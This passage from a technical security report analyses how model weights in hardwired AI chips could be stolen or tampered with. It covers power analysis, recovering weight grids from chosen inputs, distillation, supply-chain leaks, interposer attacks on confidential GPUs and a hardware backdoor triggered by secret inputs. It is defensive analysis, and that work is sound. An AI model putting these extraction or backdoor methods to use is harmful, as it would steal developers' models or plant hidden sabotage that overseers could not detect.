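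An attacker could instead hold a small electromagnetic probe over one part of the chip. Brosch and colleagues say that highly parallel chips require this kind of local measurement, but did not test it. HC1 has about 9.8 million weights per square millimetre, so even a spot 10 micrometres wide would contain nearly 1,000 weights, though not all would be active at once.

Fixed-weight chips may in one respect be easier targets than the networks Qaiss and colleagues studied. Those networks used 16-bit floating-point numbers, whose rounding often makes two neighbouring weights give identical results. A 3- or 4-bit weight has only 8 or 16 possible values, which are easier to tell apart. Qaiss and colleagues suggest that integer arithmetic might make the attack easier, but leave the question open.

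The thief must also know the numbers that enter the first layer. These come from the model's embedding table, which HNLPU keeps in external memory. A chip that stored a secret embedding table internally would make even the first layer difficult to attack.

### Hiding the power signal

The usual defence is masking, which mixes random numbers into the calculation so that an attacker cannot predict the intermediate results. *MaskedNet* (2019) applied it to a neural-network chip after demonstrating a power attack on an unprotected version. Some designs for memory arrays mask the weights, but a random number fixed in metal would be the same every time and would soon stop being useful. A hardwired chip could mask its inputs instead. It would choose a new random list r for each calculation and use the identity:

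Wx = W(x − r) + Wr

An attacker who knew x but not r could not predict the power used by either half. However, the chip would have to do every multiplication twice, which would halve its speed or double the area of its arithmetic circuits. Li estimates that masking and added power noise would increase ITA's area and power use by only 10–20%, which looks too low for full masking. Li's cheaper option, adding power noise and varying the clock timing, would cost $2 to $5 per chip.

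Another defence, shuffling, randomises the order of the calculations so that the attacker does not know which weight is in use. According to Brosch and colleagues, the number of measurements an attacker needs grows with the square of the number of possible positions. A ROM-based chip could shuffle the order in which it reads its rows. ITA could shuffle much less because its multipliers are fixed in place and many of them work at the same time.

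Designers can also try to make every calculation use the same amount of power. *Securing Weights of CIM-Based Neural Networks Against Power Analysis Attacks* (Mir, Aljuffri and colleagues, 2026) compared two circuit-level defences for digital in-memory chips. One was smaller and faster, while the other protected better against advanced attacks. For a large chip that already does many thousands of multiplications at once, such defences are probably worth adding only if the maker expects attackers to use local probes.

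### When the host can choose the inputs

A thief does not need power analysis if the chip outputs the results of its multiplications. Suppose a device holds a grid of weights W and returns y = Wx for any list of numbers x. Sending a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere returns one column of W, so a grid with n columns takes n requests. If the device also adds a fixed offset, the thief sends one more list containing only zeros and subtracts the result from the others.

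The inputs do not have to contain a single 1. Any n inputs will do if none is a combination of the others. Suppose one row of the grid contains the weights 2 and −1. An input of (1, 1) gives 1, and an input of (1, −1) gives 3. Half the sum of these results is 2, and half the difference, 1 minus 3, is −1. In general, if the inputs form the columns of a matrix X and the results form the columns of Y, then:

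W = YX⁻¹

This method would work on ITA because the host does the attention calculation, which combines information from different tokens. In the first layer, 4,096 requests would reveal the grids of weights that produce the keys and values, the two lists that the host stores in its KV cache. At 20 requests a second, this would take less than four minutes and yield about 34 million weights. The host also needs a third list, the queries, although Li's traffic estimate omits it. If the device returned the queries too, the same requests would reveal the query grid.

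**Normalisation** would change little. Language models usually rescale each list of numbers before multiplying it by the weights, and Li does not say whether the host or the device would do this. If the device did it, a common method would turn a 1 among 4,095 zeros into 64, and the thief would divide the results by 64. Sending a larger number would not strengthen a weak result, because the device would scale it back down. Normalisation also multiplies each position by a learned factor, so the thief would recover the weights already multiplied by these factors, which would work just as well in a copy.

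**Rounding** might not protect the weights either. ITA would use 8-bit inputs and 4-bit weights and return 16-bit results. With 4,096 inputs of 127 and weights of −8, the result would be about −4.2 million, but a signed 16-bit number only goes down to −32,768. To fit even this extreme case, each output step would have to represent 127 units. A single input of 127 would then change the output by one step for each unit of weight, so all 16 possible weights would remain distinguishable.

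Results of only 8 bits would be 256 times coarser, too coarse to show an individual weight. The thief could instead send random lists and find the weights that best fit all the results. If the rounding errors behaved like random noise, about 200,000 requests would identify more than 99% of the weights, which would take around three hours at 20 requests a second. Coarser rounding slows the attack but also makes the model less accurate for legitimate users.

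Nonlinear layers are a bigger obstacle. Each layer of a model the size of Llama-2-7B has a feed-forward part after attention, with about 135 million weights in three grids. Single requests would no longer isolate single weights, because the feed-forward calculation is not a weighted sum and ITA would send its result through the next layer's grids before the host saw anything. But the host could still choose the inputs and see thousands of numbers in return, so a thief could train a copy of each layer separately. This should be much easier than learning the whole model from its final answers. Potluri and Koushanfar note that seeing the results between layers makes attacks more accurate by many orders of magnitude.

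The same mathematics makes an open scan chain dangerous on chips that normally return only text. If a tester could read the lists entering and leaving each grid, ordinary text would supply the varied inputs, with each token giving one input and one result per grid. The widest grid in Llama-2-7B has 11,008 columns, so in principle a little over 11,000 tokens could be enough to recover the weights, if the inputs were varied and the results precise.

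ITA could avoid revealing its results by calculating attention on the chip. Li considers this as a way to make the device faster, and estimates that 256 megabytes of memory for the KV cache would add 51 square millimetres and about $8 per device. These figures look optimistic because they assume memory six times denser than Li's own estimate for ROM. At Li's SRAM density, the cache would take up about 640 square millimetres, more than the whole 520-square-millimetre chip planned for TinyLlama. Li's traffic figures also imply that 256 megabytes would hold only about 500 tokens of Llama-2-7B's cache, not the 2,000 that Li expects.

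Scrambling the weights inside the chip would not help against this attack. Rahman and Burleson (2025), in *Integrated Security Mechanisms for Weight Protection in Memristive Crossbar Arrays*, propose a secret key that rearranges the connections to an analog array. This could protect the weights from a thief who measures the cells directly. But the chip has to account for the rearrangement to give correct results, so someone using its normal inputs and outputs would still see the original grid.

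A chip that kept all its layers private would still reveal some weights if it returned a score for every possible next token. ITA would return 32,000 scores each time, but the model calculates them from only 4,096 numbers, so the scores follow a pattern set by the final grid of weights. With enough sets of scores, a thief could recover that grid except for an unknown mixing of its columns. The chip can prevent this by choosing the next token itself and returning only that token, but some applications need the scores.

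### When the chip returns only text

Some methods can calculate a network's exact weights from its final outputs, but they work only on small networks. Potluri and Koushanfar say they are usually limited to two or three layers. Qaiss and colleagues add that the fastest methods need high-precision numbers, typically 64-bit, and simple network designs. Someone who gets only text from a large language model would therefore have to train an imitation through distillation instead.

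A fast chip lets an imitator collect training data quickly. At 17,000 tokens a second, HC1 could produce about 1.5 billion tokens a day for a single user. IBM's researchers retrained Phi-3-mini for analog hardware using 20 billion tokens of the model's own text, which HC1 could generate in two weeks. However, they started with the model's weights, which an imitator does not have. Phi-3-mini's original training used 3.3 trillion tokens, or just over six years of output from one HC1 chip. A thief would more likely start with an open model and use the chip's answers to teach it whatever the secret model does better.

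The result would be an imperfect copy. Potluri and Koushanfar point out that it may learn a biased version of the original because the attacker usually lacks the original's training data. It would probably do best on the kinds of questions the attacker thought to ask, and worse on rare subjects or skills the attacker did not know about. These flaws may do little to protect a company whose model is valuable because it does one specialised job well.

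A thief who recovered some of the weights could combine the two approaches. Qaiss and colleagues kept the early layers they had extracted from power traces, reset the other layers and trained the network on new examples. The more layers they extracted, the less data they needed to match the original's accuracy. They tested this on small image networks, so it is unknown how much it would help with a language model.

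Companies that run their own chips can watch for suspicious use and limit how fast each customer generates text. A limit of 100 tokens a second, for example, would increase the time needed to generate 20 billion tokens from two weeks to more than six years. But a thief could spread the work over many accounts, and strict limits would inconvenience honest customers who need large amounts of text.

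These controls are much weaker once the company sells the chip. The buyer can run it day and night without the company seeing the questions or the answers. The maker could build in a permanent speed limit, but a limit low enough to hinder imitation would remove the main reason to buy the chip, which is its speed.

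## Copies of the weights outside the finished chip

Photographing a chip or training an imitation takes far more work than copying a file, so a thief would look first for another copy of the weights. The case for hardwiring assumes that no easier copy exists. But a hardwired model passes through several companies on its way into a chip. Taalas told The Next Platform that a customer can go from finished weights to working cards in two months, using a process it developed with TSMC. A typical route looks like this, though companies may divide the work differently:

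| Stage | Who usually holds it | Form of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training checkpoint | Model developer | Full-precision numbers in a file |
| Quantised weights | Model developer and chip designer | Numbers rounded to a few bits each |
| Netlist and layout | Chip designer and its contractors | Connections between gates, then shapes on each layer |
| Photomask data | Factory and mask maker | The same shapes, adjusted for printing |
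| Photomasks | Mask maker, then factory | Patterned plates |
| Wafers | Factory, then packaging company | Wiring |
| Test files | Chip designer and testing company | Inputs and expected results |
| Rejected chips | Factory, testing or packaging company | Wiring with a few defects |
| Retired boards | Operator, reseller or recycler | Wiring |

### The checkpoint stays behind

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. The developer still needs it after the factory has made the chips, to train the next version, run tests and prepare future chips. It is also more useful to a thief than the chip. HC1 stores each weight in 3 or 6 bits, while checkpoints typically use 16, so a stolen checkpoint doesn't have the quality loss that comes from using fewer bits.

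Hardwiring makes the checkpoint easier to guard because the servers that answer customers no longer need it. A developer that served a model only from hardwired chips could keep the checkpoint encrypted and offline between training runs. This would be an improvement over loading the weights onto thousands of servers, but it would depend on the developer following that practice, since the chip does not enforce it.

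### A layout file contains the model

A layout file lists the shapes that the factory will print on each layer of the chip, with their coordinates. In a hardwired chip, some of those shapes are the weights. In BitROM, each memory cell connects to one of three wires, which represent −1, 0 and +1. If those wires were at heights of 0, 100 and 200 nanometres, three neighbouring cells with connections at 200, 0 and 200 would have weights of +1, −1 and +1. A short program could extract all the weights this way. For HNLPU, the program would follow each wire from its input to a counter and record the weight assigned to that counter. The result would have none of the errors that come from reading a chip under a microscope.

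A thief who didn't know the encoding might be able to learn it from the design software. Liu and colleagues list an automatic compiler for hardwired neurons as future work. Anyone who could run such a compiler on a model with known weights could compare its input with its output.

Before sending a chip to the factory, designers also produce other files that contain the weights as they simulate the chip, estimate its power use and check that its layout matches the netlist. HNLPU's engineers could do much of this work on the shared lower layers, without the real weights, but they would still have to check the final wiring.

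A thief can convert the layout back into weights before smuggling them out. A layout file that used ten bytes for each of 8 billion connections would take up 80 gigabytes, while the same information stored as 4-bit weights would take up 4 gigabytes. A company that watches for suspiciously large transfers should therefore set its alarm by the size of the model, not the layout.

### Masks and test files

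A photomask is easier to read than the chip it prints. Lithography machines normally shrink the pattern to a quarter of its size, so a wire 40 nanometres wide on the chip starts as a line about 160 nanometres wide on the mask. Each mask shows a single layer, so no other layers have to be removed to read it. Mask makers also scan their masks for defects, using machines designed to cover the whole pattern quickly. The factory might not notice if someone copied these scans, though it would soon notice a missing mask.

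About 10 of the 70 masks for each HNLPU chip would carry weights and so differ from chip to chip, for a total of about 160 across the 16-chip system. The owner could divide these among several mask makers so that none held the whole model, but the chip factory would still receive them all.

Test files can reveal weights too. If the file for a fixed multiplier lists an input of 1 and an expected result of 7, the weight is 7. Checksum tests of whole ROM arrays avoid this problem.

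### Rejected and retired chips

Large chips often have defects. If defects fall at random with an average of 0.1 per square centimetre, a plausible rate for a mature process, the share of HC1-sized chips without any is:

e^(−0.1 × 8.15) ≈ 44%

A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 63 such chips, so around 35 of them would have at least one defect. Spare circuits might make some of these usable, but the rest would be scrap. A chip that fails because of one speck of dust still contains nearly all of its weights. It is just as useful to a thief with a microscope as a working chip, and a company may guard its scrap less carefully than its products.

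The owner should therefore count and destroy rejected chips. Breaking them up may not be enough, because even a small fragment of HC1 holds millions of weights, although a thief would have to put the fragments in order. Grinding off the metal layers would eliminate the risk.

Retired boards pose a similar risk. A graphics processor loses its copy of the model when the power goes off, and an operator can overwrite a disk before selling it. Nobody can wipe a hardwired chip, so the operator has to destroy it. If the owner has sold boards to customers, it can't be sure they will destroy the chips. But by then, newer models may have made the weights much less valuable.

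### What thieves have taken from chip companies

The best-documented recent theft was from TSMC, which makes HC1. Chen Li-ming, a former TSMC engineer, had moved to the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese supplier of TSMC's equipment. Between 2023 and 2025, he collected secrets from former colleagues to help his new employer win more orders. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026) reports that the material covered etching equipment for TSMC's 2-nanometre process. Investigators also found TSMC secrets about other advanced processes in the subsidiary's cloud storage.

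According to a Chinese-language news report, 香港中通社's *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026), TSMC engineers opened documents on their work laptops and Chen Li-ming photographed the screens with his phone. Another engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, had no access to the database, so he logged in with an unwitting colleague's password for about a year.

In April 2026, a court sentenced Chen Li-ming to 10 years in prison and three TSMC engineers to between two and six years. It also fined Tokyo Electron's subsidiary NT$150 million (about $4.8 million). Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected the remaining appeals in July, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026). Tokyo Electron stressed that neither the court nor its own investigation had found that the company organised the theft, according to Lai and Chan's *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff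 to 10 years* (2026).

In a separate case in July 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged four former TSMC employees with stealing confidential technology to pass to China (Chen, 2026, *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case*). One of them, a former deputy manager, allegedly copied 21 confidential documents (James, 2026, *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China*).

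None of these reports mentions a customer's chip layout. The nearest known case is the breach of NXP, a Dutch chip company, where hackers had access to the internal network from late 2017 to early 2020. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Dutch chipmaker NXP* (2023) lists proprietary chip designs among the stolen material and names China as the suspected sponsor. But van Gerven, in *Chinese hackers siphoned data from NXP's network for two years*, says it is unclear which designs or software the hackers took. NXP said it expected no material effect on its business. The breach became known only because investigators looking into an attack on an airline noticed connections from NXP's network.

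Chip designers face insider threats as well. In February 2026, US prosecutors charged three engineers with stealing trade secrets from Google and other companies, including material on processor security and cryptography. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California alleges in *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* that one of them transferred hundreds of Google files, and that she and her husband photographed hundreds of screens after Google cut off her access. No court has ruled on these allegations.

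A thief who could run a program on a computer that can open the chip's layout could display the weights as grids of black and white squares and film the screen. With 250,000 squares in each grid and ten grids a second, 8 billion 4-bit weights would take about three and a half hours. Photographing ordinary documents would be far too slow, since at 10,000 weights per screen the same model would take 800,000 photographs. To prevent filming, a factory would have to stop employees from running their own programs on any machine that can open the layout, or keep phones away from those machines.

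### Splitting the work between two factories

The owner can hide the weights from the main factory through split manufacturing. The main factory makes the transistors and lower wiring, and a second factory, which the owner trusts, adds the upper wiring. The main factory never receives the design of the upper wiring.

Someone who has only the lower layers of an ordinary chip can often work out much of the missing wiring, because design software places connected gates close together. In 2013, Jeyavijayan Rajendran, Ozgur Sinanoglu and Ramesh Karri used this pattern to guess most of the hidden connections in a set of test circuits.

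HNLPU would not have this weakness, because engineers would complete its lower layers before adding any weights. Those layers would reveal the size of the model's weight grids but not the numbers in them. Liu and colleagues propose this arrangement to save money on masks, but it would also suit split manufacturing unusually well.

The second factory would need good equipment, though not the best. Liu and colleagues plan to print HNLPU's upper wiring with deep ultraviolet light, which can make lines about 40 to 45 nanometres wide in a single exposure. The factory would have to align those lines with another company's wafers and print all the layers above them. If the chips didn't work, it could be hard to tell which factory was at fault. HC1 might be harder to split between two factories, because Taalas hasn't said which two metal layers it changes. If those layers are close to the transistors,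 the second factory would need equipment almost as advanced as TSMC's.

Even a perfect split hides the weights only during manufacture. The first factory could buy a finished chip and photograph it, and it would already know the lower layers. It could also hide a circuit among the transistors to leak the results of calculations once the second factory has added the weights.

### Locking the circuit with a key

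Logic locking lets a single factory make the whole chip without learning exactly what it does. The designer adds extra gates, each controlled by one bit of a secret key. If a bit is wrong, its gate flips the signal passing through it, so the chip works properly only after the owner loads the right key.

Researchers have repeatedly broken such schemes. In 2015, Pramod Subramanyan, Sayak Ray and Sharad Malik published an attack that defeated the leading schemes of the time. The attacker needs the locked design and one working chip. Software finds an input for which two possible keys would give different outputs. The attacker tries that input on the working chip, and the software discards every key that would give a different output from the chip's. If each test eliminated half of the remaining keys, 128 tests would be enough to find a 128-bit key.

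Later designs slow this attack by making each wrong key fail on only a few inputs, so each test eliminates very few keys. This is a poor defence for a neural network, because a stolen model that gave wrong results for a handful of inputs would be almost as good as the original.

The 2015 attack might not work directly on a language-model chip, which is vastly larger than the circuits in those tests, but the thief may not need it. Suppose a lock flips the signs of some of the 4,096 inputs to a 4,096 × 4,096 grid of weights. The thief can read all of the roughly 16.8 million weights from the layout and is missing only 4,096 signs, which might be found by training the model with everything else fixed. A lock that scrambled the weights more thoroughly would take up more of the chip and use more power. It would also rely on a key stored in every chip, and IOActive's work on antifuses shows that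 a thief with a microscope can get at keys too.

### Loading the weights after manufacture

Analog arrays leave the factory blank, which removes most of the copies listed in the table. Rejected chips contain no weights if the factory finds the defects before anyone loads the model. The owner can load the weights at a site with a small staff and no internet connection. At the end of a chip's life, the owner can overwrite the cells if the write circuit still works.

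The remaining copies are the checkpoint, the file for loading the arrays, and the chips themselves. A company worried mainly about factories and contractors would have far fewer copies to protect than with a hardwired chip. The secure weight module would have the same advantage.

### A factory that changes the chip

A factory that can read the weights can also tamper with the model. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor, a hidden feature that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger. The backdoor is split between the model and the chip so that neither would look suspicious alone.

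The attacker first changes the weights of one to three neurons. In the simplest version, one neuron responds only to a small patch of the image. Suppose its weights for four pixels are 1, −1, 1 and −1, and its offset is −1.5. If the pixels are all grey, with a value of 0.5, the result is −1.5. If they match the trigger, which is white (1), black (0), white and black, the result is 1 − 0 + 1 − 0 − 1.5 = 0.5. The result is positive only when the patch closely matches the trigger, so a hidden circuit can detect the trigger by checking just the sign bit. A second circuit then adds a large number to the score of the attacker's chosen answer.

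Amgain and colleagues tested the attack on image classifiers. The models gave the attacker's answer for 93% to 100% of images containing the trigger with the altered hardware, compared with at most 0.6% without it. Accuracy on normal images fell by less than 3 percentage points. The extra circuits added at most 0.1% to the chip's area in a design for a 45-nanometre process, which the team did not manufacture.

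A hardwired chip would make this attack easier. On a general-purpose chip, the attacker has to control the software that assigns the work so that the altered neurons run on the altered circuits. On a chip built for one model, each neuron always runs on the same circuits. An owner that uses its own software to load an analog array can choose where the neurons go, so the factory can't know their locations in advance.

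The seal also makes tampering harder to detect, because the owner can't read the weights back. An owner who kept the original model could compare the chip's outputs with those of an exact simulation. Altered weights would cause small differences even on normal inputs, but these might not show if the chip returned only text. A checksum of the ROM would detect altered weights more reliably.

Neither check would find an added circuit that did not change the weights. A language model receives its text as token numbers, so a rare sequence of them could trigger a hidden circuit without relying on the model. The circuit could then make the chip output its internal results, which would let the attacker work out the weights. HAMLOCK's circuits can also stay inactive until the chip has run a set number of times, long after the owner has finished testing it.

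Swarup Bhunia, one of HAMLOCK's designers, told Help Net Security that he expects the method to carry over to language models (*A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*). He recommends inspecting the manufactured silicon for added circuits and monitoring the model's internal behaviour while it runs. Inspection under a microscope destroys the chip, so the owner can check only samples. Monitoring a sealed chip is difficult because its internal results never leave it. The monitor would have to be on the chip too, and the same factory would probably make it.

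## Hardwired weights compared with encrypted weights

The main alternative to hardwiring is confidential computing, which decrypts the weights only inside areas that the processor closes off from the machine's operator. Companies can already buy this protection, use it with any model, and change the weights whenever they like. Hardwiring has to protect weights considerably better to be worth choosing for security alone.

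### How a confidential GPU handles weights

A server for AI models has a central processor (CPU), which runs the serving software, and usually several graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the arithmetic. With confidential computing, the serving software runs in a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the CPU encrypts with a key that the host's operating system never receives. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Intel's older system, SGX, protects individual programs. Nvidia extended the protection to GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and kept it in the Blackwell generation.

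Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe how the machine starts up. Loading a secret model would typically go like this:

1. The GPU checks that its firmware carries Nvidia's signature, then agrees on a temporary key with the driver in the virtual machine.
2. The CPU and the GPU each sign a report on the hardware and software they are running. This is called attestation.
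3. The model's owner checks both reports and sends the virtual machine the key to the weights.
4. The virtual machine decrypts the weights, encrypts them again with the temporary key and leaves them in shared memory for the GPU to collect.
5. The GPU decrypts them into its own memory and blocks outside access to it.

In this mode the GPU also disables a common debugging port and the performance counters that could reveal what it is computing.

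The protection reduces speed only slightly. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models with and without it on a server with eight B200s. It slowed inference by about 1–3% when the software was configured well. The GPU did arithmetic as fast as before, but encryption added at least 12 microseconds to each command from the CPU. Software that sends many small commands for every token can therefore lose 30–40% of its speed. Recording the whole sequence of commands once and replaying it as a unit reduces this loss. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per step, encryption made each step take 2.41 times as long when the CPU sent the commands separately, but only 1.04 times as long when it replayed a recording. Asad and Grunseid measured only speed and did not test whether the protection works.

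A GPU cannot multiply by encrypted weights, so the weights end up unencrypted in its memory, as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025) points out. The H100 uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in the same package as the processor. To read it directly, an attacker would have to open the package of a working GPU and probe the connections inside. Gu and colleagues consider this difficult and likely to ruin the chip, and Nvidia's threat model excludes this kind of attack.

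Published accounts do not settle whether Blackwell encrypts its HBM. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) lists HBM encryption as an improvement over the H100. Asad and Grunseid also write that the weights stay encrypted in GPU memory, but their detailed list of what the B200 encrypts includes only the links between chips. According to Nvidia's release notes, one Blackwell product, the RTX PRO 6000, encrypts the data it sends to its memory chips, but those chips are outside the processor's package and easier to reach than HBM.

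*Tessera* keeps weights encrypted in main memory on small devices, and the chip decrypts them only as it copies them into a small memory next to the arithmetic circuits. The key goes straight from a secure part of the chip to the decryption circuit. Someone who taps the memory bus, or freezes the memory chips to preserve their contents after a power cut, gets only encrypted data.

### Cheap attacks on the memory bus

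In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on confidential computing that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot.

| Attack | Memory type | Equipment cost | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under $50 | Contents of memory protected by SGX; also faked attestation on SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | An SGX attestation key |
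| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys from SGX and TDX; signing keys from a virtual machine protected by SEV-SNP |

Battering RAM, an attack that KU Leuven announced, uses an interposer to tamper with memory addresses. The interposer behaves normally during the computer's start-up checks (The Hacker News, 2025). It later grounds two address lines, so that two different addresses lead to the same memory cell (Keysight, 2025). The attacker can then use one address to reach data that the CPU protects only at the other.

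WireTap and TEE.fail only monitor the traffic. WireTap extracted its key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. Some of the same researchers applied the method to newer servers in TEE.fail. Chuang, Seto and colleagues describe in *TEE.fail* how they built their equipment from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons, although an earlier estimate had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

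Both attacks exploit the CPU encrypting identical data the same way every time, so an attacker who cannot decrypt the data can still recognise it when it comes back. For example, when the CPU signs an attestation report, the signature depends on a secret one-time number, k. The software processes k a few bits at a time and fetches a matching value from a table for each group of bits. With groups of four bits, the table has 16 entries. The attacker records the encrypted form of each entry as the CPU fills the table, then watches which ones the CPU fetches. Each fetch reveals four bits, so 64 fetches reveal a 256-bit k.

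The attacker can then calculate the private key, d. A signature contains two public numbers, r and s, and h is a digest of the signed message. With all arithmetic done modulo a fixed public number:

s = (h + rd) / k, so d = (sk − h) / r

A single signature was enough for Chuang and colleagues to extract an Intel key.

The attacker needs physical access and control of the operating system, both of which a cloud operator already has. Intel's servers spread their data over at least eight memory modules and the interposer monitors only one channel, so Chuang and colleagues changed the system's kernel to put the secret data on the module they were monitoring. The attack itself takes about three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

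Someone with an attestation key can sign a false report that an unprotected computer is protected. Chuang and colleagues also presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own, and ran GPU workloads with no protection while passing Nvidia's check. They did not steal a model this way, but an owner who trusted such a report would send the key that decrypts the weights to the attacker's machine.

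Reading weights directly from the bus would be harder. The CPU encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks, and each block holds 32 four-bit weights, which have far too many possible combinations to list. It may still be possible, since Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists a 2024 attack called HyperTheft that extracted weights by exploiting leaks from encrypted data.

Intel and AMD do not plan to fix this. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that such physical attacks remain out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the same and rules out mitigations. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that no software update could change how its current CPUs encrypt memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur nevertheless list protection against interposers on DDR memory among Nvidia's goals, although Nvidia depends on the CPU makers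 for this protection and they do not promise it.

Some users now accept attestation only from machines they know are in secure data centres. This blocks the cheap attack, but it means trusting the operator again, which confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary. No stronger bus attack seems to have become public by December 2026.

### The same four attackers

The table below compares a confidential GPU with a well-designed hardwired chip, which returns only text and has no working test port. It leaves out the training checkpoint, which the owner must guard in either case, and distillation, which neither design prevents.

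| Attacker | Encrypted weights on a confidential GPU | Hardwired weights |
|---|---|---|
| Remote intruder | Has to break into the confidential virtual machine, but can then copy the weights as a file | Finds no file of weights on the server |
| Someone who controls the host | Cannot read the protected memory unless the CPU or its firmware has a flaw | Cannot read the weights through the chip's normal connections |
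| Someone who holds the hardware | Gets only encrypted data from a machine that is switched off; may get the key to the weights by attacking a running one with equipment costing under $1,000 | Can photograph the chip whether or not it works, for at least tens of thousands of dollars |
| Supply-chain insider | Never receives the weights, but could add a circuit that leaks them later | Can copy the weights from the chip's layout |

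Hardwiring's clearest advantage over encryption is against software attacks. A confidential virtual machine contains an operating system, drivers and a serving program, all of which can have bugs. Gu and colleagues warn that an attacker who breaks into the virtual machine also defeats the GPU's protection. They cite twelve studies of flaws in SEV-SNP and TDX, which they say require timely updates to the processors' built-in software. A hardwired chip's server also runs software, but that software doesn't handle the weights.

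Encryption is better against factory insiders, and against thieves who carry equipment away, because a GPU loses its weights without power.

Hardwiring seems to protect weights better than encryption against someone with access to a running machine, because photographing a chip costs far more than an interposer. How much this cost difference matters depends on where the machine is. In the owner's guarded building, an intruder would have to install the interposer on a live server without anyone noticing, but would only have to steal a hardwired chip. On a customer's premises, nobody would notice either attack, so the cost difference matters more.

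### A short key and a large chip

Adding one bit to an encryption key doubles the work of guessing it and costs the owner almost nothing. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and a machine that tested a billion billion of them every second would need more than 10⁵¹ years to try them all. The cost of photographing a chip grows only in proportion to its area, so an owner who wants to double the thief's microscope time must also pay for twice as much silicon. Hardwiring can therefore make theft expensive but not practically impossible, and theft becomes less expensive as microscopes improve.

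In practice, thieves steal encryption keys instead of guessing them. A key is so short that a small leak is enough to expose it, as in the WireTap and TEE.fail attacks. IOActive's work on antifuses suggests that a thief could read a key out of a chip's permanent memory for less than $10,000. A hardwired model has no such short secret, so a thief has to collect billions of weights, either from the chip or from a file that someone failed to protect.

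### One secret in every chip

An owner can encrypt the weights with a different key for each machine. This makes theft harder, because a thief who has recovered half of one machine's key and half of another's cannot combine them. The owner can also stop sending new models to a machine that may be compromised. Separate keys do not limit the damage after a successful theft, however, because every copy decrypts to the same model.

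With hardwired chips, a thief can combine readings from several copies of the same chip. The thief loses one chip in a failed attempt, and the owner cannot change the weights in the others.

Encrypted systems can have the same weakness if their designers give many machines the same key. Chuang and colleagues attacked Secret, a blockchain network with a market value of $57 million, in which every participating machine holds the same master key. Extracting the key from one machine exposed the whole network. Attestation has a related problem if an owner accepts reports from any genuine Intel CPU, because an attacker who steals one CPU's key can forge reports for any computer. Owners can avoid this by accepting reports only from specific CPUs in known locations.

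### Erasing the weights in an emergency

If intruders enter a data centre, the staff can protect encrypted weights by cutting the power. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that the GPU's temporary keys disappear when it resets. Its memory soon loses the unencrypted weights too, and the weights on disk are useless without the key. The owner can reload the model from a backup elsewhere. Such emergencies are unlikely, but RAND lists armed break-ins and military takeovers among the ways to steal weights.

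Hardwired chips would have to be destroyed one by one. If it took two minutes to remove a chip and grind off its metal layers, one person would need more than 33 hours to destroy 1,000 of them.

Analog arrays fall between hardwired and encrypted weights. The owner can overwrite the weights, but only while the array has power, so an intruder who cuts the power first gets them intact. *Enabling Secure in-Memory Neural Network Computing by Sparse Fast Gradient Encryption* considers encrypting the whole array at every shutdown and decrypting it at every start, but rejects this because it would be slow, use a lot of energy and wear out the cells, many of which survive only a million to 10 billion writes.

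### Putting encrypted weights in ROM

A designer could combine the two approaches by encrypting the model before making the photomasks. The ROM would contain only encrypted weights, and the chip would receive the key each time it started. The chip would keep the key in volatile memory, so staff could erase it in an emergency by cutting the power. The layout files, photomasks and rejected chips would be useless without the key. Every chip would still need the same key because the masks are the same, but a thief who extracted it from one chip would also have to photograph the ROM or steal the layout.

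Encrypted weights would be difficult to decrypt fast enough for HC1, which uses its 3 gigabytes of weights about 17,000 times a second, or 51 terabytes a second. A circuit for AES, the standard encryption method, might decrypt one 16-byte block per cycle. At 1 gigahertz that is 16 gigabytes a second, so HC1 would need about 3,200 of these circuits. It could not decrypt the weights once and store them, because that would require enough rewritable memory for the whole model, which the ROM was meant to replace. A chip that generated 1,000 tokens a second would need only about 190 circuits, but it would lose most of the speed that makes hardwiring attractive.

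HC1 may also have no suitable place for the decryption, since Bajic says that the same transistor stores a weight and does the multiplication.

### Locking only part of the model

Cheaper schemes encrypt or rearrange a small part of the model, in the hope that the rest is useless without it.

*Preventing DNN Model IP Theft via Hardware Obfuscation* (Goldstein, Patil and colleagues, 2021) describes a scheme that swaps groups of weights within each layer, with each bit of a secret key controlling one swap. In tests on three image classifiers, accuracy without the correct 32-bit key fell by 17% for ResNet18, 22% for AlexNet and 62% for ResNet50. Swapping single rows or columns lowered accuracy by at most 2%, with keys of up to 64 bits. A hardwired chip could use the same idea by adding switches that reorder the results between layers. A 32-bit key has only about 4.3 billion possible values,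 so a serious design would need a longer one.

Cai and colleagues look for the few weights that matter most. They calculate how quickly the model's error grows as each weight changes, pick the weights with the steepest slopes, and move each one slightly in the harmful direction:

altered weight = original weight + ε × (sign of the slope)

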